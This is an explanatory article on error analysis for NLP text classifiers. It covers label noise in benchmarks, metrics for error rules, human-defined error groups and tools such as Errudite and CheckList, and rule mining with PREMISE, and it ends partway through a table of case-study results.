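# Explaining model failures in natural language processing: error analysis methods and their reliability

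## What counts as an error, and what it means to explain one

Text classification means giving a text one label from a fixed list. It is among the most common uses of natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. *Annotation Error Detection* (2022), a survey of ways to find wrong labels in datasets, gives as examples sorting news by category, judging the sentiment of a text and recognising a user's intent. A text classifier, the program that assigns the label, is usually a neural network that has learned from labelled examples, so there are no written rules to consult when it makes a mistake.

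Error analysis is the study of the cases a classifier gets wrong. *Azimuth* (Gauthier-Melançon, Marquez Ayala et al., 2022) describes its goal as understanding where and why a model succeeds or fails. It also reports that practitioners tend to do the work with custom scripts and spreadsheets, guided by intuition, and often rush or skip it. Where a model fails and why it fails are separate questions, and an answer to the first can easily be mistaken for an answer to the second. Both questions depend on having a list of errors, and compiling one is less simple than it looks.

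### Two labels for one film review

A film-review classifier labels each review positive or negative. Researchers usually test such classifiers on Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, which holds 25,000 training reviews and 25,000 test reviews from the film site IMDB. The labels come from the reviewers' own star ratings, not from annotators who read the reviews. *Thumbs up?*, an early machine-learning paper on the task, pointed out that reviewers often attach a rating that a program can extract, so researchers don't have to label the reviews by hand. In the Stanford data, according to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a review counts as negative if its score is 4 or less out of 10 and positive if its score is 7 or more.

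Write x for the review, f for the classifier, f(x) for the label the classifier gives, and y for the reference label, the one that the dataset counts as correct. The error indicator is then

e(x) = 1 if f(x) ≠ y, and e(x) = 0 if f(x) = y.

The error rate is the fraction of examples in a dataset that the classifier f labels incorrectly. Here f includes every step between the raw text and the final label, including any text cleaning. When the classifier is a large language model following written instructions, f also includes those instructions. Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* that a benchmark score applies to a model under a particular prompting procedure.

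The indicator compares the predicted label with the reference label, and either can be wrong. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) includes two IMDB reviews with incorrect reference labels. In one, the reviewer complains of silly clichés and a ruined ending and calls the content "pretty horrible", but the label is positive. In the other, the reviewer says the film was better than expected and recommends it, but the label is negative. The indicator would count two errors for a classifier that labels both reviews correctly.

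Two studies estimated how common such cases are in the IMDB test set. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag 1,310 suspicious labels and showed each review to five crowd workers. For 725 reviews, or 2.9% of the test set, fewer than three workers agreed with the original label. Chong and colleagues suspected that some of the workers had barely read the texts, so they rechecked the same 1,310 reviews with a stricter procedure. They confirmed 769 of the labels. In 183 cases a majority agreed on a different label, and in 358 no label had a majority, which makes 541 reviews in total, or about 2.2% of the test set. The two rounds found similar numbers of clearly wrong labels (173 and 183), but only 105 reviews were in both groups, which shows that rechecking labels is itself error-prone.

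Two per cent may be negligible when comparing overall accuracy, but it matters more in error analysis, which looks only at the errors, where wrong labels are concentrated. A classifier with 95% accuracy on the IMDB test set has 1,250 errors. If it classifies all 183 clearly mislabelled reviews correctly, they count as errors and make up nearly 15% of that list. Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019) found a higher share in *Sentiment analysis is not solved!*. They trained four sentiment classifiers on six datasets of English sentences and collected the 1,113 test sentences that all four got wrong. They judged the reference label incorrect in 277 of these, or a quarter. Selecting sentences this way favours that result, since a wrong label is likely to make all four classifiers fail, but an analyst looking for hard cases would naturally make the same selection.

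Correcting the labels can change how good a model appears to be. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) studied a related task, judging whether a text is factually consistent with its source. With corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, while DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained on the original labels, fell from second to eighth among nine models. The size of GPT-4's gain is uncertain because the experts rechecked only labels that a group of language models, including GPT-4, had disputed. Wrong labels that the group agreed with stayed in place.

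The opposite failure occurs when the classifier and the reference label are wrong in the same way. Then e(x) is 0, and no analysis that starts from e(x) will find the mistake. Chong and colleagues produced this effect deliberately in a dataset of tweets, where the task was to tag each word's part of speech. They replaced growing shares of the labels with mistakes that human annotators had made. With the more realistic kinds of mistake, measured accuracy appeared to rise while accuracy against the clean labels fell. Human mistakes follow patterns in the text, and a model can learn those patterns and score higher on a test set that contains the same mistakes.

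### Where errors come from

A wrong reference label is thus one source of error. The others are the model, its training data, the text itself, and the preprocessing.

The clearest sign that the model is responsible for an error is that another model does better on the same texts. On hotel reviews, Barnes and colleagues measured 69.7% accuracy for a classifier that uses only which words occur, not their order, and 84.2% for BERT, a neural network pretrained on a large body of other text. Both were tested on the same sentences and labels, so the gap has to come from differences between the models.

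Training data cause errors when they differ from the texts the classifier is later used on, or when their labels are bad. In *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors*, Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues (2021) studied a system that marks names of people, places and organisations in text. Its F1 score, which combines how many of the marked names are right with how many of the real names the system finds, was 0.93 on the dataset it came from and 0.61 on a second one with a wider range of topics. Hedderich and colleagues searched for words that went together with the errors, and several of these suggested causes other than the new topics. One pattern consisted of the codes for left and right brackets, a trace of different preprocessing. Another was "Wall Street", which the two datasets label by different conventions. A third group of words, "God",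 "Jesus" and "Samuel", came from Bible passages in which no one had marked any names, so every real name the system found there counted as an error.

Careful people disagree about how to label some texts. A review can praise the acting and criticize the plot, and annotators with only two labels to choose from must then give a verdict that the text does not contain. Barnes and colleagues marked 185 of their sentences as mixed in this way, and nearly a third of these had a clause with "but". *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes annotation errors, where someone chose a label for an invalid reason, from human label variation, where people chose different labels for valid reasons. A simple count of disagreements includes both, but only the annotation errors need correcting. Where labels vary for valid reasons, e(x) = 1 means that the classifier departed from one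 defensible reading. Tichý and colleagues conclude more generally that agreement with reference labels measures conformity to a working definition, which leaves open whether the definition is a good one.

### Systematic error and noise

Some errors are isolated, as when a strange misspelling or a one-off joke makes a classifier mislabel a text. We cannot infer anything about other texts from such errors. Hedderich and colleagues consider errors from noise inherent in the task relatively benign and are concerned only with systematic ones. Here, errors are systematic if they recur on texts that share a describable property, at a rate above the model's overall error rate. A set of texts with such a property is an error group, often called a "slice" in the literature.

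The comparison with the overall error rate matters because reading only the errors can hide which words are associated with failure. Hedderich and colleagues illustrate this with five invented questions about a picture, three of which a model answers wrongly. The words "how" and "many" appear together in two questions and "ducks" appears in four, and the model gets two of each wrong. Someone who reads only the errors therefore sees "how many" and "ducks" equally often. But the model fails on every "how many" question and on only half of the questions about ducks, which is slightly below its 60% error rate for the whole set.

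*Do It Right!* (Patterson, South and colleagues, 2026), which is about software that extracts facts from medical records, defines systematic errors by a common cause rather than a shared property. The cause might be a term missing from the dictionary, and one repair removes all the errors. A developer would like to know the cause, but establishing it takes investigation, whereas anyone with a list of texts, predictions and reference labels can check for a shared property. Texts that share a property may still fail for unrelated reasons.

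### "Hardly" in numbers

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 film reviews and gets 100 of them wrong. An analyst notices that the word "hardly" occurs in 50 of the reviews, and that the classifier mislabeled 30 of those.

| Reviews | Misclassified | Correctly classified | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With "hardly" | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Without "hardly" | 70 | 880 | 950 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

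The analyst can now state a rule: if a review contains "hardly", the classifier mislabels it. A rule in this sense has a condition that a person can read and check in the text, joined to a claim about the model's output or its errors. (When the condition is the presence of certain words, the rule is a token pattern.) Four figures describe it:

- Rule precision is the share of texts meeting the condition for which the claim holds: 30/50 = 60%.
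- Coverage is the share of all texts that meet the condition: 50/1,000 = 5%.
- Error recall is the share of all errors that fall under the rule: 30/100 = 30%.
- The ratio to the base error rate is rule precision divided by the overall error rate: 60%/10% = 6.

None of these figures is enough to judge a rule on its own. The rule "the classifier mislabels every review" has 100% coverage and error recall, but its precision is 10% and its ratio is 1, so it doesn't identify reviews where errors are more common. A rule that matches only the exact text of one misclassified review has 100% precision but accounts for just one error in a hundred. Error recall equals coverage times the ratio (0.05 × 6 = 0.30), so a rule with small coverage can account for a large share of the errors only if its ratio is high.

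The ratio depends on the choice of baseline. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), a paper on medical images, compares cases that have a property with cases that lack it. In this example, that means comparing 60% with 70/950, or 7.4%, which gives a ratio of about 8 from the same data. Two published ratios are therefore comparable only if they use the same baseline.

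If "hardly" had nothing to do with the errors, we would expect about 5 errors among its 50 reviews. For a word chosen in advance, 30 is far more than we would expect by chance. The precision of 60% is still uncertain because there are only 50 reviews, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 46% to 72%. A word picked because it had the best figures among thousands would need a stricter test, on reviews not used in the search.

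### What the figures leave open

So the analyst knows where some of the model's errors lie. A company could use this knowledge to send reviews with "hardly" to a human reader and catch 30 of the 100 errors by checking 50 texts. But the analyst still does not know which property of the text makes the model err, or what happens inside the model when it does.

At least three explanations fit the table equally well. The classifier may ignore "hardly" and label "hardly a masterpiece" positive because of "masterpiece". It may instead have learned a shortcut, a surface feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a good reason for it. Perhaps most training reviews with "hardly" were negative, so the word now pushes the output towards negative even in "I had hardly sat down before I was laughing". Or the word may not cause the errors. It may simply appear in long, ironic or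 mixed reviews that the classifier would get wrong even if the word were removed, or whose reference labels are unreliable.

The output depends on the word only under the second account. Under the first, "hardly" helps make the review difficult, yet deleting it would not change the classifier's label. A pattern can therefore occur alongside errors without the model depending on it, and we cannot distinguish these cases by counting errors.

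Barnes and colleagues show that looking more closely at the texts can improve an explanation. Of the sentences their four classifiers all got wrong, 97 contained negation, which suggests that negation is hard. They then compared sentences with negation that the classifiers got right and wrong. The distance between the negating word and the word it applied to was almost the same in both groups, 2.7 words in the wrong cases and 2.5 in the right ones. But the negation did not affect the expression of sentiment in 80% of the correctly classified sentences, compared with 25% of the misclassified ones. They interpret this to mean that the classifiers had learned to ignore most negation, which does no harm when the negation is irrelevant to the sentiment. Whether the negation affects the sentiment is a better candidate explanation for the errors than whether the sentence contains a negation, and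 a similar split might separate the 20 correct "hardly" reviews from the 30 wrong ones. However, this evidence comes only from comparing existing texts, and no one changed a sentence to see whether the label would change.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, while a global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The "hardly" rule is global, so it may not explain the error on a given review. Some of the 30 errors may come from ignored negation and others from a bad label.

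Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, whether or not it is accurate about the model. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reaches its output. The rule that the classifier fails on "hardly" is plausible because a developer who hears it will think of negation at once, and the rule will seem to explain a great deal. The counts give no evidence that it is faithful, since they would be the same under all three accounts.

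## Error groups defined by people

Researchers usually study a classifier's errors by reading some of them, sorting them into categories by hand and reporting the percentages. Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016), in *Bidirectional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*, did this for BiDAF, a neural network that answers a question by picking out a span of words from a passage. They drew 50 wrong answers at random. Half had imprecise boundaries, as when the model answered "1 to 7" instead of the dataset's "articles 1 to 7". Another 28% involved complicated or ambiguous syntax, 14% paraphrase and 4% outside knowledge. Questions that needed several sentences accounted for 2%, as did mistakes in splitting the text into words.

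People analyse text classifiers in the same way. *Exploring ChatGPT for Toxicity Detection in GitHub* (2023) sorts ChatGPT's mistakes on programmers' comments into sarcasm, toxicity that depends on context, subtler forms such as passive aggression, and 46 cases where the human label was wrong. More recently, *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), which studies toxicity in fan communities for otome, a genre of romance games, also relies on people reading a subset of the errors. A reader can recognise sarcasm that a simple word count would miss, but the percentages are much less reliable than they look.

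### What 50 errors can show

Suppose an analyst samples 50 of a film-review classifier's errors and judges 10 of them sarcastic. With p = 10/50 = 0.2, n = 50 and z = 1.96, the 95% interval (in Wilson's version, which suits small samples) is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n) = 0.221 ± 0.109,

or 11% to 33%. If the classifier makes 1,250 errors in all, sarcasm could account for anything from about 140 to about 410 of them. Finding 40 in a sample of 200 would narrow the interval to 15–26%. Small categories are worse off. One case in 50 gives an interval from 0.4% to 10.5%, and a category that makes up 2% of all errors has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of not appearing in the sample at all.

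In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) looked at ten papers with analyses of this kind. The samples contained 50 to 200 errors, 85.5 on average, and often covered less than 5% of the model's errors.

A larger sample of errors would still lack the comparison with correct cases that the questions about ducks called for. How often the classifier fails on sarcasm depends on how common sarcasm is overall:

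error rate on sarcastic reviews = (sarcastic share of errors × overall error rate) / sarcastic share of all reviews.

If the classifier gets 10% of all reviews wrong and 20% of those errors are on sarcastic reviews, the errors alone don't show whether it handles sarcasm badly. That depends on how common sarcastic reviews are in the dataset. The classifier fails on 40% of them if they make up 5% of the dataset, on 10% if they make up 20%, and on 5% if they make up 40%. The second rate equals its overall error rate, and the third is half of it.

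Researchers also tend to infer causes from error categories. In *Comparative Analysis of Neural QA models on SQuAD*, Wadhwa, Chandu and Nyberg (2018) observed that the R-Net model made fewer boundary errors and suggested that this was "perhaps because" of its self-attention, a mechanism that relates each word in a text to the others. This explanation may be right, but counting error types can't test it.

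### From categories to queries

Wu and colleagues built Errudite, an interactive program for error analysis, on three principles: defining each error group precisely, counting correct cases as well as errors across the whole dataset, and testing a suspected cause by rewriting inputs. They demonstrated it by analyzing the errors of the model BiDAF on SQuAD, a dataset of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages.

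A query language lets people define error groups precisely. It has names for the parts of a case: the question q, the passage c, the reference answer g and the prediction p(m) of model m. Functions compute attributes of these parts, such as length, part of speech, the type of a named entity (person, date, organisation) or the word overlap between two parts. Operators combine the attributes into conditions. For example, "long questions" becomes length(q) > 20, and anyone can run the same condition on another model or dataset.

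Wu and colleagues asked ten people who had built question-answering models to recreate two published categories of BiDAF errors as queries. For "imprecise answer boundaries", the participants were confident that they had matched the original, rating their match 4.8 out of 5 on average, yet their groups contained between 13.8% and 45.2% of all errors. One participant allowed the predicted span to be off by up to two words on each side, while another required a high overlap score without an exact match. The groups averaged 30.9% of errors, compared with the published 50%. For the second category, questions needing several sentences, the average was 13.5%, compared with the published 2%. Both averages lie outside the sampling intervals for the original figures (37–63% and 0.4–10.5%). A different implementation of BiDAF may explain part of the difference from the published figures, but not the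 spread among participants, who all worked from the same predictions.

The second principle is clearest in the claim that BiDAF identifies the type of answer a question needs but easily confuses the correct answer with other entities of that type. (Four of the ten participants independently made this claim about numbers.) For example, when asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, BiDAF names John Debney, who arranged the 1996 version, instead of Murray Gold. A query for such cases finds 192 questions, or 5.7% of BiDAF's errors. This seems to support the claim, but adding the query's conditions one at a time and including correct answers leads to a different conclusion.

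| Questions | Exactly correct |
|---|---:|
| All | 68% |
| Reference answer is a named entity | 80% |
| … and the passage has other entities of that type | 79% |
| … and the prediction is of that type too | 88% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that BiDAF is not particularly worse when there are potential distractors, and the participants who had held the claim rejected or revised it. The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A correct prediction always has the right type, so the last condition removes only wrong answers and was bound to raise the accuracy. The 80% also includes the questions with distractors, so the 79% should instead be compared with accuracy on the questions without them. If half of the entity questions have distractors, accuracy on the other half is 81% and the conclusion stands. If nine in ten have them, accuracy on the rest is about 89%, and distractors are a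 serious handicap.

For the third principle, Wu and colleagues replaced the wrongly chosen entity with the symbol "#" in all 192 cases. BiDAF then gave the correct answer in 91 of them, kept to the same place in the passage in 45, and chose another wrong span in 56, almost always another entity of the right type. So distractors do seem to be involved in many of these errors, whatever their effect on accuracy overall. Some caution is in order, since deleting the model's wrong answer gives the right one a better chance whatever led the model astray. (Counterfactual edits as a test of dependence get a section of their own.)

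Another rewrite shows that an obvious cause may be only part of the explanation. BiDAF treats "1641-1679" as one word, so it can't return the year 1679 alone. Wu and colleagues found 26 errors that looked like this. Their rule for putting spaces around the dash applied to 13 of them, and only four of those became correct.

Participants also spent part of their 90-minute sessions exploring BiDAF freely. Each reported at least one finding, with an average of 2.1, and they rated Errudite as making findings much easier to reach (4.9 out of 5). They found rewriting less useful than queries (3.6 against 4.8), and a few worried about side effects of the edits. The study had no comparison group, and participants judged the correctness of their own findings, so it is better evidence that hand-made categories are ambiguous than that Errudite leads people to true conclusions.

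### Tests written in advance

Errudite's groups come from an existing dataset, so a kind of text that is rare there will hardly show up. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, take the opposite route with CheckList, a method borrowed from software testing. The tester starts from what the model ought to be able to do, such as handle negation, names or changes over time, and writes cases for each capability. There are three kinds of test:

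- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple texts with known labels, often generated from a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}".
- An invariance test makes a change that should leave the prediction alone, such as replacing one place name with another.
- A directional test makes a change with a known effect. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline should not make its sentiment more positive.

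Invariance and directional tests compare two of the model's predictions, so they need no reference labels. An invariance failure shows that an irrelevant change to the input altered the prediction, but it does not show which of the two predictions was wrong.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with the research models BERT and RoBERTa. Changing a location altered Google's prediction for 20.8% of tweets. The three commercial services failed on 90% to 100% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't".

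The negation results best show how such tests differ from grouping observed errors. BERT and RoBERTa were trained on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews. In its validation set, 18% of the sentences contain negation, and the models got 91.5% and 93.9% of those right, compared with 92.7% and 94.8% overall. An analyst grouping the errors by negation would have found almost no difference. But when a template put neutral words between the negation and the sentiment ("I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great"), BERT failed on 74% of the sentences and RoBERTa on 30%. The models may ignore most negation, as Barnes and colleagues concluded about their classifiers, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary reviews.

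The failure rate on a template depends on which sentences the tester chose to generate. The template's coverage and error recall, in the sense of the "hardly" table, are unknown because nobody knows how often such sentences occur among the texts the classifier will meet. Passing also proves little. The commercial services correctly labelled sentences such as "I am a black woman" neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues conclude from this only that the services are not unfair enough to fail such simple tests.

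### Ready-made groups for text classifiers

Writing queries and tests takes time, so the Azimuth tool of Gauthier-Melançon and colleagues comes with many groups already defined. It uses fixed rules to attach "smart tags" to each text, and the user can filter the dataset by tag and see the accuracy for each group. Some tags describe the text, for instance that it is very short or has no verb. Others mark texts that have no similar training example, or whose similar examples carry a different label, with similarity measured using numerical representations of meaning. Others record how the model behaves, such as whether its prediction changes after a typo or a change of punctuation. Azimuth also displays saliency maps, which estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction.

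In their case study, Gauthier-Melançon and colleagues examined a classifier that sorts requests to a digital assistant into 150 intents. Its accuracy on the validation set was 94%. It did about 5 points worse than average on texts of fewer than three words, and about 25 points worse on texts whose neighbours had conflicting labels. Using the neighbour tags, they also found 18 mislabelled texts in the validation set and 25 in the training set, including four labelled "change accent" instead of "change account". From the word displays, they found that the classifier recognised questions about whether a restaurant accepts reservations largely by the plural "reservations", and made mistakes when the text had the singular.

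The tags vary in how much they explain. Accuracy was about 20 points below average on texts where a change of punctuation altered the prediction. This tag may help a company decide which predictions to distrust, but it marks texts on which the model's decision is unstable, so lower accuracy is expected. A person also couldn't identify these texts by reading them. A reader can see that a text has no verb, and a developer can respond by collecting more such texts. However, verbless texts are often short as well, and the accuracy figures alone don't separate the effect of the missing verb from that of length.

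### When the instructions are at fault

The groups so far describe texts, but when the classifier is a language model following written instructions, an error may also come from the instructions. Social scientists now commonly give a model a codebook (the written definitions of the categories) and have it label thousands of documents. Tai and Li (2026) propose an audit for this situation in *When F1 Is Not Enough*.

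The audit starts from counts. For each category k, precision P is the share of documents given label k that have k as their reference label, and recall R is the share of documents with reference label k that the model finds. F1 is 2PR/(P + R). A category qualifies for review if its F1 is clearly the lowest, or if it has the largest gap between P and R and that gap is clearly different from zero. The confusion matrix, a table of reference labels against predicted labels, then shows which categories the model mixes up. Only at this point does a person read documents, five to ten for each pattern of confusion, and assign the pattern to one of four sources:

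- *Model error*: the codebook clearly supports the reference label, and the model did not apply it.
- *Reference-label issue*: the codebook supports the model's label, or similar documents have different reference labels.
- *Codebook defect*: the wording is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, and a clarification would fix it without changing what the category means.
- *Substantive issue*: only a new criterion, which the codebook does not contain, could settle the case.

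Tai and Li revise the codebook only for the third of these, and only if the same flaw recurs in most of the documents reviewed. They then compare the old and new wording on documents they did not use in the diagnosis.

Their first application was to a codebook of twelve types of political violence in Pakistan, which Llama-3.3-70B used to label news reports. The category "other" had the lowest F1, 0.40, and the model labelled 30% of the documents in that category "assassination". The codebook described "other" mainly as anything that fitted nowhere else, while a note under "assassination" covered any body found with bullet wounds, with no mention of whether the victim had been a target. After Tai and Li rewrote both entries, F1 for "other" on the held-out documents rose from 0.43 to 0.54, with a 95% interval for the gain of 0.03 to 0.19. The average F1 over all twelve categories barely changed,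 from 0.731 to 0.734.

Government attacks on civilians was another weak category, with a recall of 46%. Here, though, near-identical reports of soldiers destroying militants' hideouts had opposite reference labels. Tai and Li left the entry unchanged because a rewrite would only have taught the model to reproduce the inconsistency.

The second codebook sorts politicians' statements about European summits by whether they claim credit, share it, shift blame or merely describe. The model overused the "descriptive" label, applying it wrongly to 29 of the 70 documents it placed there. Under one clause, statements that Europe "must" or "should" act counted as descriptive, but another part of the guidance allowed credit for future actions. After Tai and Li resolved this conflict, F1 on held-out documents rose from 0.59 to 0.65 for shared credit and fell from 0.62 to 0.61 for "descriptive".

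Five documents are a very small basis for a diagnosis. Even if they were a random sample, three out of five would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 23% to 88%. The held-out comparison makes up for much of this because it changes the suspected cause and measures the result, but it still tests the wording for only one model. When Tai and Li repeated the work with a second model, Gemma-4-31B, the violence revisions also helped. But a clarification of shared credit written for Gemma's mistakes raised Gemma's F1 for that category by 0.044 and lowered Llama's by 0.029. Tai and Li also point out that better agreement with the reference labels does not establish that the new definition is the right one.

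### What people think of, and what they miss

Human hypotheses are useful because people know what the task requires. A person can say that negation should reverse a judgement, and can write sentences to test this if the dataset contains few. The resulting groups make sense to the people who have to act on them and often point to a repair, as the clause about "must" and "should" did. A hypothesis chosen beforehand also needs a less strict statistical test than a word picked as the best of thousands. In practice, though, people get their hypotheses from reading errors. If they then measure the groups on the same data, as Errudite's participants did, they lose this advantage, and the figures will tend to overstate the support for the hypothesis.

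The objection to error groups defined by people is that nobody tests for a failure they haven't imagined. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to find faults in a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. The six who worked unaided tested 3.2 capabilities on average and found 2.2 faults they rated worth fixing. Six others, who had a short list of capabilities to consider, tested 7.5 and found 5.5. Adding templates raised the number of faults only to 6.2, so most of the improvement came from reminding people what to look for. Experienced teams also miss failures. The Microsoft team behind one of the commercial services already had its own negation benchmark, but in a five-hour session with CheckList it still found many faults it hadn't known about.

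A list of capabilities widens the search, but a person has to write it. That person would probably not have thought to include the codes for brackets that Hedderich and colleagues found among a name-recognition system's errors, or the singular of "reservations". Human hypotheses are useful for checking and repairing suspected failures, but they are a poor basis for claiming that no others exist. Finding failures that nobody suspects requires starting from the errors themselves, as iSEA and other programs do when they learn rules from them.

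## Rules learned from a classifier's errors

An analyst who does not know where a classifier fails can compare its labels with the reference labels and mark each text "correct" or "misclassified". A second learning algorithm can then use these marks as labels to find a short list of human-readable conditions that hold mostly for the misclassified texts. This algorithm needs no access to the classifier's internals, and it can check every word in the vocabulary.

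Another neural network might predict the classifier's mistakes more accurately than a list of rules, but the analyst would then have to explain that network too. Learning rules instead sacrifices some accuracy for conditions that people can read. The rules should also leave some errors uncovered, because a list that covered every odd misspelling would be long.

### Why rule miners return too much

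The simplest search treats each text as the set of words it contains, ignoring order and repetition. A vocabulary of 10,000 words then allows about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples. Standard rule miners score each combination separately and return every one that passes a threshold. If a model often fails on questions with "how" and "many", it will usually also fail often on questions with "how", "many" and "people", or with "how", "many" and "the". All three combinations then pass, although they reflect the same weakness.

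According to Hedderich and colleagues, most such methods find millions of rules even in pure noise. Subgroup discovery, a related technique, returns only the k strongest combinations, but the user has to choose k, and the top k may all be variants of one rule.

Large vocabularies make this worse because most words are rare, and a rare word can easily reach 100% rule precision by chance. If a classifier mislabels 10% of texts, a word that occurs in three texts has a chance of about 1 in 1,000 that all three are errors. Among 10,000 such words, about ten would reach 100%. Rules are also harder to learn when the classifier is accurate. If only 5% of the texts are errors, a learner that aims for accuracy can score 95% by predicting that the classifier made no errors, and it gains little by adding rules.

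### How PREMISE scores a pattern

Hedderich and colleagues used the program PREMISE to find the bracket codes and "Wall Street" among a name-recognition system's errors. PREMISE scores a whole set of patterns together, so adding a pattern that repeats what the others cover does little to improve the score.

A PREMISE pattern joins one or more clauses with "and". Each clause is either a single word or a set of words of which exactly one must occur. For example, a pattern can require "what" and exactly one of "color", "colors" and "colour". To keep the search manageable, PREMISE tries such a set only if its words rarely occur in the same text and have similar word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning, learned here from web pages and Wikipedia). For each word, the search covers at most five neighbours, the words with the most similar embeddings. For "color" these are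 "colour" and "colors", but also "purple", "colored" and "gray".

The score comes from the minimum description length principle, which prefers the model that allows the shortest complete description of the data, counting the description of the model itself. Imagine sending someone the words of every text when that person already knows which texts the classifier got wrong. If a word occurs in k of n texts, there are C(n, k) possible sets of positions for it, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Picking out the right set takes

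log₂ C(n, k) bits.

If the word is concentrated among the errors, it is cheaper to send its positions separately for the n₁ misclassified and the n₂ correct texts, in which it occurs k₁ and k₂ times:

log₂ C(n₁, k₁) + log₂ C(n₂, k₂) bits.

In the earlier example, "hardly" occurs in 50 of the 1,000 reviews and in 30 of the 100 errors. The table compares it with a word that also occurs in 50 reviews but appears at the same rate in the errors as in the other reviews.

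| Word | Unsplit | Split by label | Saving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "hardly" (30 errors, 20 correct) | 282.3 bits | 84.6 + 134.9 = 219.5 bits | 62.8 bits |
| Evenly spread word (5 errors, 45 correct) | 282.3 bits | 26.2 + 253.7 = 279.9 bits | 2.4 bits |

Stating the pattern also adds about 31 bits to the description. Naming one word out of 10,000 takes log₂ 10,000 = 13.3 bits, and the remaining terms in the formula, which mostly encode the counts, make up the rest. Even with this addition, the pattern for "hardly" shortens the description by about 32 bits, whereas a pattern for the evenly spread word would lengthen it by about 28 bits. For a word found in 50 reviews, the classifier must get about 22 of them wrong, compared with the 5 expected by chance, before stating the pattern shortens the description.

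There are far too many possible sets of patterns to try them all, so PREMISE builds one step by step:

1. It starts with no patterns and sends every word unsplit.
2. It lists candidates: single words, pairs of words, an existing pattern with one more word, and two existing patterns merged. It skips pairs that seldom occur together.
3. For each candidate, it calculates the change in total description length and applies Fisher's exact test. The test gives the probability that a pattern would be at least this concentrated among the errors (or among the correct texts) if its occurrences were scattered at random. Only candidates with p below 0.01 stay in.
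4. It adds the candidate that shortens the description most. If this is a merged pattern, it removes the patterns that went into it.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until no candidate shortens the description.

This is a greedy search, since each step takes the best immediate improvement, and it may miss the best overall set.

PREMISE needs Fisher's test because its score not only compares errors with correct texts but also rewards words for occurring together. Suppose "special" and "effects" both occur in the same 50 reviews and nowhere else, and the classifier mislabels 5 of these. Sending the two words separately takes 564.6 bits, and sending them as a single pattern takes 279.9. This saves nearly 285 bits, while stating a two-word pattern takes only about 52. Using the score alone, PREMISE would accept the phrase even though it has nothing to do with the errors. Fisher's test rules it out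 because 5 errors in 50 is the expected number. When Hedderich and colleagues removed the test in an experiment with planted patterns, PREMISE's F1 score for recovering them fell from above 0.92 to between 0.3 and 0.4.

### Tests with known patterns

Nobody knows all the true patterns in a real classifier's errors, so Hedderich and colleagues first used artificial data. They generated 10,000 rows from a vocabulary of 1,000 words, split the rows evenly between two labels, and planted combinations of two to five words. Each combination appeared in about 150 rows, 90% of them under one label. They also varied the size of the vocabulary, the balance between the labels, the strength of the association and the amount of noise.

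PREMISE's scores stayed close to 1. Subgroup discovery mostly scored below 0.4 and Cortana, another program of that type, below 0.6, even though this version of the score gave credit for fragments of a pattern. Subgroup discovery also had the advantage of being given the number of patterns to find and their maximum length. In a later summary, *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns*, Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues (2023) count more than ten competing methods. Some did not finish a single run in 12 hours, and the other seven performed poorly, often returning thousands of patterns where there were only a few.

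A second set of tests used about 3,400 real English sentences with 12 planted patterns. The F1 of above 0.92 comes from these tests, and it held up when the experimenters marked up to 40% of the sentences with a pattern as correct, or some sentences without a pattern as errors. However, the planted patterns had exactly the form that PREMISE looks for. For the either-or sets, the experimenters also gave the words in a set similar artificial embeddings. The results show that the search works, but real errors may not follow patterns of this kind.

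PREMISE did less well on differences more like those in ordinary prose. Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What's the Difference?*, compared pairs of text collections written by a language model, after changing one collection in a known way. In stories about doctors, men made up half of the doctors in one collection and 60% to 90% in the other. PREMISE found the difference in pronouns at every level except 60%, while a simple weighted word count found it at all levels. With 80% men, PREMISE needed 50 stories per collection and found nothing with ten.

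Strict testing can miss real differences. If 100 of 200 stories in one collection have male doctors and 120 of 200 do in another, the one-sided p is about 0.03, which would fail PREMISE's test. PREMISE had near-perfect scores on artificial data, but its F1 was only 0.37 on e-mails that differed in phrases of up to ten words, largely because it found only parts of the phrases. Every other method that could process the e-mails scored 0, so PREMISE was still the best choice for longer patterns, but its scores on artificial data are a poor guide to how much it will find in real text.

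### Questions about pictures and names in the news

The first case study on real errors was about visual question answering, where a model answers a written question about a picture. Hedderich and colleagues analysed Visual7W, which chooses among four answers and gets 54% right, and LXMERT, a later model with a validation score of 70%. The datasets contained about 28,000 and 26,000 questions. The number of patterns varied widely between methods.

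| Method | Visual7W | LXMERT |
|---|---:|---:|
| PREMISE, patterns for errors | 29 | 41 |
| PREMISE, patterns for correct answers | 26 | 34 |
| Decision tree | 4,309 | 3,371 |
| SPuManTE (significance testing) | 575 | 951 |
| Subgroup discovery (number set in advance) | 100 | 100 |
| CLASSY (ordered list of rules) | 19 | 36 |
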